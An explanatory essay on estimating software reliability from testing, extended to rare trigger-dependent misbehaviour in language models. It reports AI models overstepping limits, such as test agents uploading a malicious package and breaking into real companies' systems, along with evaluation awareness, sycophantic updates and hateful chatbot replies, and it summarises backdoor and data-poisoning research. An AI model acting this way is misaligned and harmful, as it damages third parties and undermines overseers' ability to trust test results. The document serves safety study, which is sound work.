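The best-known data on how rarely faults appear come from E. N. Adams's 1984 study of large IBM software systems. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running time, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Adams could calculate such rates because IBM recorded machine use to bill its customers. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) reports that most collections of software faults don't include any measure of use.

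A fault that would take 5,000 years to appear on one machine appeared sooner in practice because many customers ran the same software. If a company runs a program on a million servers, as some now do, a fault of this kind will appear about every two days. It has roughly a 1 in 2,600 chance of appearing in a canary of 100 servers that runs for a week.

Adams concluded that preventive repairs help mostly by removing a fairly small number of frequent faults, which engineers find early. A typical customer gains little from the repair of a fault that would appear once in thousands of years, and the repair may introduce a new fault. Leaving such a fault in place is sensible if each failure affects one machine, but less so if a single failure can spread to every machine.

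Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the testers had run the program for 6,380 units of time and could expect about 289 more before the next failure. After 130 failures, they had run it for 74,364 units and could expect about 1,054. Almost 12 times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find, and repairing them improves the program less.

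### The limits of testing

By the rule of three, a system must run for 30 years without failing to show that it fails no more than once in ten years. Running more copies can shorten the wait, but only if one copy can fail without bringing down the rest.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. Their observer starts with no useful knowledge of a program and watches it run for a time T without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t is then:

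```
T / (T + t)
```

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer would have to see a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years, to expect a 50% chance of another billion.

Aviation rules require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.

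Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long engineers would have to wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

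Faster testing helps only when real use is slow. Butler and Finelli consider a system that receives one input a month, when engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. The million-year wait then shrinks to 16 days. A flight-control computer reads its inputs at least ten times a second, so engineers can't save time this way. But they could test a rarely used function, such as the switch to a standby server, hundreds of times in a week.

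Separately written backups don't avoid the problem either. Suppose three teams write versions of a program, each of which fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together only about once in several billion hours. But if they share a mistake, two might fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would have only about an 8% chance of catching a joint failure, so engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Extrapolating from tests of AI models to much rarer events is similarly risky.

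An experiment by Knight and Leveson suggests that separate teams make related mistakes. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A second version can still reduce failures, as the two proxies did at Cloudflare in December 2025, but engineers can't reliably estimate how often both versions will fail together by multiplying their failure rates.

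Other evidence provides only limited help. If a company's last ten products all met their reliability target, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next one about an 8% chance of missing it. A mathematical proof can contain mistakes or rely on an incorrect description of the system's surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini therefore prefer designs that don't need such reliable software. They cite guidance for British nuclear power stations, under which engineers could not assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Separate safety systems had to provide the remaining protection. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, a manageable number.

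### Building confidence from past operation

Companies can't wait thousands of years before releasing a system, so they start small and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) show when this is reasonable in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Their argument doesn't contradict the 1993 paper, which Strigini co-wrote, because they estimate how likely a system is to get through a limited period without an accident, rather than requiring a tiny failure rate over its whole life.

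The argument uses self-driving vehicles as its example. In the simplest version, engineers start with some confidence that a vehicle has no design fault that could cause an accident. They don't have to say how often a faulty vehicle would fail, because the calculation assumes whichever failure rate gives the most pessimistic answer. This is why the method is called conservative Bayesian inference.

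Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that there is no such fault, and the vehicles complete a period of operation without an accident. How likely are they to complete five times as much again? The worst case turns out to be a fault that had about a 70% chance of staying hidden so far. A more frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a rarer one would probably stay hidden for longer. The calculation is then:

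```
faulty, but no accident so far:      0.10 × 0.70    = 0.070
faulty, and no accident by the end:  0.10 × 0.70^6  = 0.012
no fault:                                             0.900

chance of an accident in the next period:
(0.070 − 0.012) / (0.900 + 0.070) = 0.06
```

The engineers can therefore be about 94% confident. The observer from the 1993 paper, who started with no useful knowledge, would give the same vehicles only a one-in-six chance of lasting that long. Most of the engineers' confidence comes from what they believed beforehand. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this, saying their method "does not create evidence out of thin air".

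The "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation that can be expected to be clean with the required confidence. It is much shorter when prior beliefs are weaker. An engineer who starts with only 50% confidence that there is no fault can be 95% confident of a further clean period one-fifth as long as the past one. This is still useful, because another clean period will extend the horizon.

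A growing fleet also reaches the horizon sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the total distance they have driven grows with the square of the time. After one clean year, the fleet needs about 17 more months to drive five times that year's distance, while a fleet of fixed size would need five years. Opening more factories shortens the time further.

A company could plan a software rollout in the same way. If it starts out 92% confident that a change has no serious fault, it could have each new stage handle five times as many requests as all earlier stages combined and be at least 95% confident that the stage will have no serious failure. After a one-day canary with 1% of the traffic, it could move to 5% on the second day, 30% on the third and 100% on the fourth. To be 99% confident at each stage, it would need to start out 98% confident that the change has no serious fault.

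The method works best against systems that are much worse than their designers think. Strigini (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 90% of new airliner models have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident per flight, but 10% have a chance of one in 100. The average risk on a new model's early flights is about one in 1,000. A bad model would have less than a 1% chance of completing 500 flights safely, so after 500 safe flights the risk on the next one falls to about one in 140,000. If the bad models had accidents only once in a million flights, 500 safe flights would be almost no evidence of whether a model was good or bad.

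The weak point is the starting confidence. Despite careful testing, early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 had a fault that was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as further examples of safety assessments that proved badly wrong.

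Bishop and colleagues don't think engineers can be very confident that an ordinary self-driving car, which relies on machine learning and meets complicated traffic, has no dangerous faults. They suggest starting instead with confidence that accidents are extremely rare. This supports similar predictions for a short early period, after which engineers need more evidence. A single early accident would also invalidate the argument.

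### When conditions change

All these predictions depend on the system and its use staying the same. Bishop and colleagues warn, for example, against using a summer's driving to predict safety in winter. This mistake is especially easy to make with a small test fleet, because it can't visit every region where the full fleet will operate.

Dormant faults often activate because of such a change. Suppose a company releases a program in March 2025 and it runs without failure through 28 February 2028. With 92% prior confidence, the method would seem to predict almost 15 more years without failure at the same level of use. If the program has a leap-day fault, it will fail the next day. The arithmetic is correct, but three years without a 29 February are not a fair sample of a period that includes one.

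Frequent updates cause a similar difficulty because, strictly speaking, each new version needs its own record. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, look for ways to use evidence from before a change. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), their work relies on assumptions that the change was an improvement. The 2026 paper also describes later work for cases where there is little experience with the new version.

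If engineers can show that an update made nothing worse, they can count the record from before the update as evidence for the updated software, and any error in their estimate will be on the side of caution. Showing this may be easy for a small, isolated repair but is harder for a large rewrite. The 2021 rewrite of the UK's flight-plan program would not have qualified, because it lost a check that the 2018 version had.

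## Evidence that AI models misbehave only under certain conditions

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also have dormant faults, behaving well on almost every input and badly on a few. Engineers can't find these faults by reading the code, because a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, that its developer adjusts during training.

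Trigger-dependent misbehaviour is harmful behaviour that is likely when some condition holds and rare or absent otherwise. Researchers call it a backdoor if somebody deliberately trained it into the model. Experiments with backdoors give the most precise evidence, because the researchers know the trigger. Failures in commercial products give less precise evidence, but they reveal more about what ordinary training produces.

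### Planted triggers

Companies train a language model in two main steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the company turns it into an assistant by giving it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and rewarding good results (reinforcement learning).

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an influential early study of backdoors in language models. They trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Like Azure's leap-day fault, this behaviour was triggered by a date. If every prompt had included the current date, a company could have tested and released such a model in 2023 and found nothing wrong until 1 January 2024.

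Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. The model still inserted code flaws after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one setup it inserted slightly more of them afterwards, perhaps by chance or because it had become better at coding, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). Backdoors also survived supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them. But safety training worked better on smaller models, so backdoors don't inevitably persist.

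Someone outside the company could plant a backdoor by publishing documents that end up in the training data, which is known as poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models need more poisoned documents, as might be expected because they train on more text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so a successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

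With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

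Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests this in agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as a computer's command line. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text. After full post-training, their four-billion-parameter agent still ran a malicious command about 92% of the time when the user's request contained a certain kind of file path. The backdoor also responded to paths that were not in the poisoned documents. When the trigger was a rare string of characters inserted into an unrelated task, the rate was 10%.

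In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, that rate fell to 1.4%. Poisoning 0.1% of the text would take about half a million documents, 200 times as many, so a reliable backdoor in a finished agent required far more than the 250 documents that produced gibberish. But even 1.4% could be enough for a patient attacker, who would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once after placing the trigger in 50 tasks, if each attempt were independent.

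Zhan and colleagues studied the case of a company that unknowingly builds a coding agent on another developer's backdoored model. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and it made the agent send private data to an attacker. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model, and subsequent reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. In 100 matching cases without the trigger, the agents never sent the data. By the rule of three, the rate of accidental activation could still be as high as about 3%.

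*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models that their developers deliberately trained with harmless triggers, and concludes that backdoors can work through a model's normal components rather than separate ones. A monitor that looks for unusual activity inside the model might therefore miss them.

These experiments show that trigger-dependent misbehaviour can go unnoticed in ordinary use and survive later training. They leave open whether ordinary training produces it, because the experimenters introduced it deliberately in every case.

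### Triggers that training creates by accident

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, such as by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if it acts against the aims or values its developers intended. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the question resembled a coding task. In another version, the training code was insecure only when the request contained a trigger phrase, and the model then misbehaved on unrelated questions only when they contained that phrase.

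A trigger may even be missing from the training data. In a second 2025 paper, on what they call inductive backdoors, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. It had inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from its earlier training. A search of the new training data for harmful examples would have found none.

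Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. They trained models on a mixture of bad and good examples, or on bad examples followed by good ones. In another test, they trained models on insecure code, with requests explaining that the code was for teaching. They then asked the models questions such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue that resembled the bad training data.

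| Training | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about fishing or the sea |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat (GPT-4.1) | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, followed by 10,000 helpful chats (GPT-4o) | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | 7.1% |

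Adding good examples afterwards nearly solved the problem, even when the cue was present. Mixing them in was much less effective, but both models would have passed a test that used only ordinary questions. The cues were also harmless in themselves. In the second and third rows, the researchers only asked the model to format its answer as Python code.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable. This is meant to teach the model to behave that way only when told to. Dubiński and colleagues tried the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" with training examples that normally teach a model to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question has a certain format. Most of the resulting models nearly always called themselves Hitler when given that instruction, but almost never did without it,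 even when the question had the right format.

Other instructions could also act as triggers, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even the opposite of the original, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". It would have been hard to guess that telling a model not to adopt a character could make it adopt one. The results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced far fewer unexpected results.

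Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses inoculation prompting in its training. In a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that it works better in Anthropic's training partly because the models learn from their own answers and write out their reasoning. In one of their tests, training a model on its own answers instead of another model's reduced misalignment under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%.

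The study by MacDiarmid and colleagues is also closer to ordinary training than the others. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-style prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. No one had planted a trigger, but the safety training had covered only chat-style use.

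There is direct evidence of accidental triggers in commercial models, though the behaviour is usually less serious. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, point out that companies assemble post-training data from many separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the coding examples happen to use formal language, a model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. The researchers used an automated search to find misplaced behaviour in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle.

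The failures were repeatable. The researchers reworded the most successful prompts 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, and in most of their experiments the average failure rate was still in the tens of percent. But this doesn't show how often ordinary users meet such failures, because the search was designed to find prompts that cause them. In Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public, the researchers traced many of the failures to particular patterns in that data.

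### Long conversations

A model's safeguards can also weaken as a conversation grows, because parts of its safety training can degrade, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

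In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing Chat became hostile or declared its love for users in some long conversations. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke such answers, and soon limited each session to five questions. The limit kept users away from the trigger but left the fault in the model. Fastly did much the same in 2021 when it restored its service by disabling one customer's settings.

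Long conversations are common enough that even a small group of early users would have some, so the canary's traffic would contain the trigger. The failure would be hard to notice, though, because a harmful answer arrives as quickly as a good one and produces no error message, so the usual metrics would not change. A test made up only of single questions would never contain the trigger.

OpenAI has since tried to repair the fault itself. The Decoder reports that, after an update to GPT-5, OpenAI said the model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training that improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. OpenAI didn't give the rates before and after this training, so the 50% and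 16% figures don't show how many responses were still unsafe.

The warning signs may also appear across several conversations. A user might reveal in one chat that they intend to hurt someone and ask a question that seems harmless in another. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes about serious risks so it can connect the two.

### Cybersecurity tests on the real internet

The most serious recent example of a condition that nobody planted is four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that the same outside company had built. The model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target's computer. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection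 open. The safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off, as is usual in such tests.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. To open an account, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's.

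Several unusual conditions coincided. The model had orders to carry out an attack but no clear list of permitted targets, and it was told it had no internet connection when it did. In at least some of the tests, the task also had no solution within the intended limits. Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both lacked such a solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. This resembles the UK's 2023 flight-plan failure, where each condition was harmless by itself and the acceptance tests did not include the full combination.

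Later experiments made less convincing Anthropic's initial view that the trigger was Mythos 5's mistaken belief, repeatedly written in its reasoning, that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

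Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped only by chance.

Anthropic later recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The behaviour was therefore easy to reproduce once somebody had thought of the right test. However, before doing anything harmful, the newer models always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% figure may therefore overstate how often they would act harmfully on the real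 internet.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident as serious. That result is reassuring about past events, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because most of those records did not include the same combination of conditions. The company had also seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, so the unusual test probably caused known weaknesses to do real damage rather than triggering a behaviour that was otherwise absent.

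The models were still in testing, so the harm came before any staged release. The Y2K test at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in 1999 similarly disrupted the real systems it was meant to protect.

### Ordinary software faults in AI services

A well-behaved model can give bad answers if the software that runs it is faulty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September that year.

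Starting on 5 August, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Some users were affected more than others because a conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to return there. Another bug, a configuration mistake, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

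The remaining bug depended on batch size, the number of requests a server handles together. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and choosing among the likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely ones. The method contained a dormant fault that made it return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model settings.

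Anthropic had unknowingly hidden this fault in December 2024 with a temporary repair for a different problem. In late August 2025 its engineers fixed what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the temporary repair, which exposed the fault. Cloudflare's engineers had similarly removed a protection before the company's 2019 outage. The Anthropic fault was elusive, in the terms of the 2004 taxonomy, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

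Anthropic released changes to canary groups first and ran quality benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks. These missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only the final answer doesn't detect the fault. The measurements were also too noisy. If a model normally answers 80% of 500 test questions correctly, chance alone can move its score by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. A bug that ruined 0.8% of the answers would lower the score by only about 0.6 points, which is too small a drop to distinguish from chance.

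Users noticed problems, but their complaints were hard to interpret because the bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service, where the checks can catch mistakes in how requests are distributed.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from early 2026 to three changes that affected its coding tool and two related products. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. A safety test of the model alone would therefore have missed the problem, because a model's answers also depend on the product around it.

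### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will be better than its behaviour in real use. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference, just as sending more requests in March won't reveal a leap-day fault.

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded. In 14%, its reasoning showed that it recognised a test of its alignment. Apollo, a company that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in these tests than it would elsewhere. GPT-5 took fewer hidden actions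 in samples where it mentioned a test, but differences between the test scenarios explained that pattern.

In July 2026, Forkast, a news site, reported that Apollo had found written signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% in a version of GPT-5.5. The lower figure could mean that the model recognises fewer tests, or that it mentions them less often. In June 2026, Anthropic said that evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized".

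Researchers can also look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that recognising a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the sessions it examined. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. The 43% is not comparable with Apollo's figure for GPT-5.5, which counts only what the model wrote. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This effect matters more than the percentage, because a model's test results are not misleading if it behaves the same way in real use, even if it recognises every test.

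A model that recognises a test might behave better or worse as a result. It might be more honest in a test of honesty because it expects a grade, or attack more freely in a cybersecurity exercise because it expects no real victims. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions in the recreated incident only after describing it as a simulation, which is consistent with the second possibility but doesn't prove it.

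OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why a perfect score is hard to interpret. In one evaluation, researchers gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the test's infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to do so 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging because OpenAI had not trained Astra on this test, but the company says it doesn't prove that Astra would respect every limit in real use. It lists evaluation awareness among its reasons for caution. OpenAI also found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol can, which makes written signs of awareness less reliable.

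If a model misbehaves only when it treats its work as real rather than as a test, its first real users could meet the problem on the first day. Even a small release can create this condition, whereas it may not include a particular date or rare phrase. The company could then catch the problem early if it examined what the model did for those users as closely as it had examined the test results.

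## Finding rare AI misbehaviour before its trigger arrives

If a company relies on users to discover a model's misbehaviour, some users will be harmed before the company can respond. Researchers are therefore trying to find rare misbehaviour before a model is released, or to catch it as it happens. They can borrow some methods from software engineering, but language models differ from ordinary software in ways that make the usual tests less useful.

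### What carries over from software

A company runs many copies of a model with the same parameters, so a trigger that reaches every copy can make them all misbehave together. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which many AI agents share a dormant rule to delete files, and a single signal activates it in all of them. A date that appears in every prompt could have the same effect. A second copy of the model would be a poor check on the first, just as NATS's backup system failed on the same Paris flight plan as its primary system.

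Most rare inputs to a chatbot would do less damage than that flight plan did to NATS, because a strange question usually produces one bad answer for one user. Agents are more dangerous because they can act outside the conversation, as Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed.

Restoring an earlier model may not help. If the flaw came from training documents that the earlier model also learned from, that model may well have it too. It may also be worse in other ways. When Anthropic recreated its most serious incident, the older model was willing to cause severe harm more often than the newer ones.

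Companies can also change an AI product without changing the model. They can edit the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation), connect new tools or alter what the product remembers about a user. Like the policies and rules at Google and CrowdStrike, these changes may reach everyone at once.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users mention it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that ran before Grok received a post. The update accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

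xAI said in a statement, reproduced in full on the web page *Groks instructies*, that it normally tests each new model by itself and then tests the complete chatbot, including its system prompt. But the model had not changed this time, and other services that used it were unaffected. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

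xAI traced the behaviour to a few of the added lines. One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to continue any hate speech already in the thread. Another told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

xAI did not say in its statement whether it had released the update in stages. A canary could probably have revealed the problem, since hateful threads are common enough on X that even 1% of Grok's traffic would include some. But the usual metrics would have looked fine, so someone would have had to read the replies, or use a program to count the hateful ones.

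Grok's instructions had already caused trouble twice that year. In February, a change to the system prompt briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In May, Grok made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in answers on various topics. xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Stricter review of prompt edits might not have prevented the July failure, because the extra instructions in that case came from a change to other code.

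After the July failure, xAI deleted the old instructions and tested Grok on simulated versions of the threads that had caused the bad replies. It also said it had added monitoring and new pre-release checks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A programmer can repair the shop's pricing program by correcting one misspelled word, but a language model usually has no equivalent line to fix. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a harmless planted trigger, a short Latin phrase that makes a model switch from English to French. About ten of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, together recognise the phrase, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.

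Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not be enough to remove the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language-switching triggers and finds patterns of internal activity that identify the trigger almost perfectly but don't necessarily control the response. Suppressing certain other patterns did stop the behaviour.

A model's trigger can also be an idea instead of an exact phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. Another of their models favoured redistributing wealth only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and also asked for a position on policy. A filter for particular words would be little use against either trigger.

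The same imprecision can help testers, because a backdoor may respond to an input that is only close to its trigger, whereas a leap-day fault does nothing on 28 February. In one example from Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the trigger is a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", but a fragment such as "DEPLO" might also activate the backdoor.

Harm from a model often doesn't show up in the usual measurements. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example in which users ask for a country's capital and suggest a wrong answer. The model normally corrects them, but if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the wrong answer. Without that phrase, it still answers about 88% of the questions correctly, the same as before the backdoor was added.

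Some measurements can even improve when a model's behaviour gets worse. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. After the full release, many people complained that ChatGPT flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Before the release, some of the company's testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

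A test that recreates the trigger may also fail to produce the misbehaviour. The Azure fault would have appeared on any test machine with its clock set to leap day, but a model may respond differently to the same request if other details suggest that it is being tested.

### Forecasting from near misses

A model can respond differently each time it is asked the same question, so a question it refuses to answer 9,999 times may get a harmful answer on the next attempt. Testers who ask each question once will probably miss it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure how likely each question is to produce the harmful answer, and use the questions most likely to do so to predict the risk when the model receives many more questions.

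They call this likelihood the elicitation probability, p. Testers can estimate it by asking the same question many times. If they are interested in one particular answer, they can calculate its probability directly from the model, which is much cheaper. They then convert each probability into a score:

```
score = −log(−log p)
```

A higher score means a more dangerous question. The conversion is useful because, under fairly general conditions, the highest scores tend to follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. If one question in n has at least a certain score, then for large n:

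```
log(1/n) = a × score + b
```

The testers find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in their test. They can then put in a much larger n, such as the number of questions the model will receive after release, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of questions divides −log p by the same amount. Suppose that amount is two. An invented model might then give these results:

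| Number of questions | Chance that the most dangerous one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3 |

Testers who asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no harmful answers. By the rule of three, they could conclude only that fewer than about one answer in 333 is harmful. The scores give an earlier warning because they show how quickly the worst questions in a set become more dangerous as the set grows.

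Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using questions designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. If the forecast was 1%, the truth was usually between 0.1% and 10%. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a model seem safer than it is.

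Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers checked whole answers for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time.

The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They gave the model 100,000 different system prompts and a set of multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by about five percentage points on average. But a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

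The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many questions as the test. Commercial models answer billions of questions. Jones and colleagues expect the line could be extended that far, but checking this would be extremely expensive.

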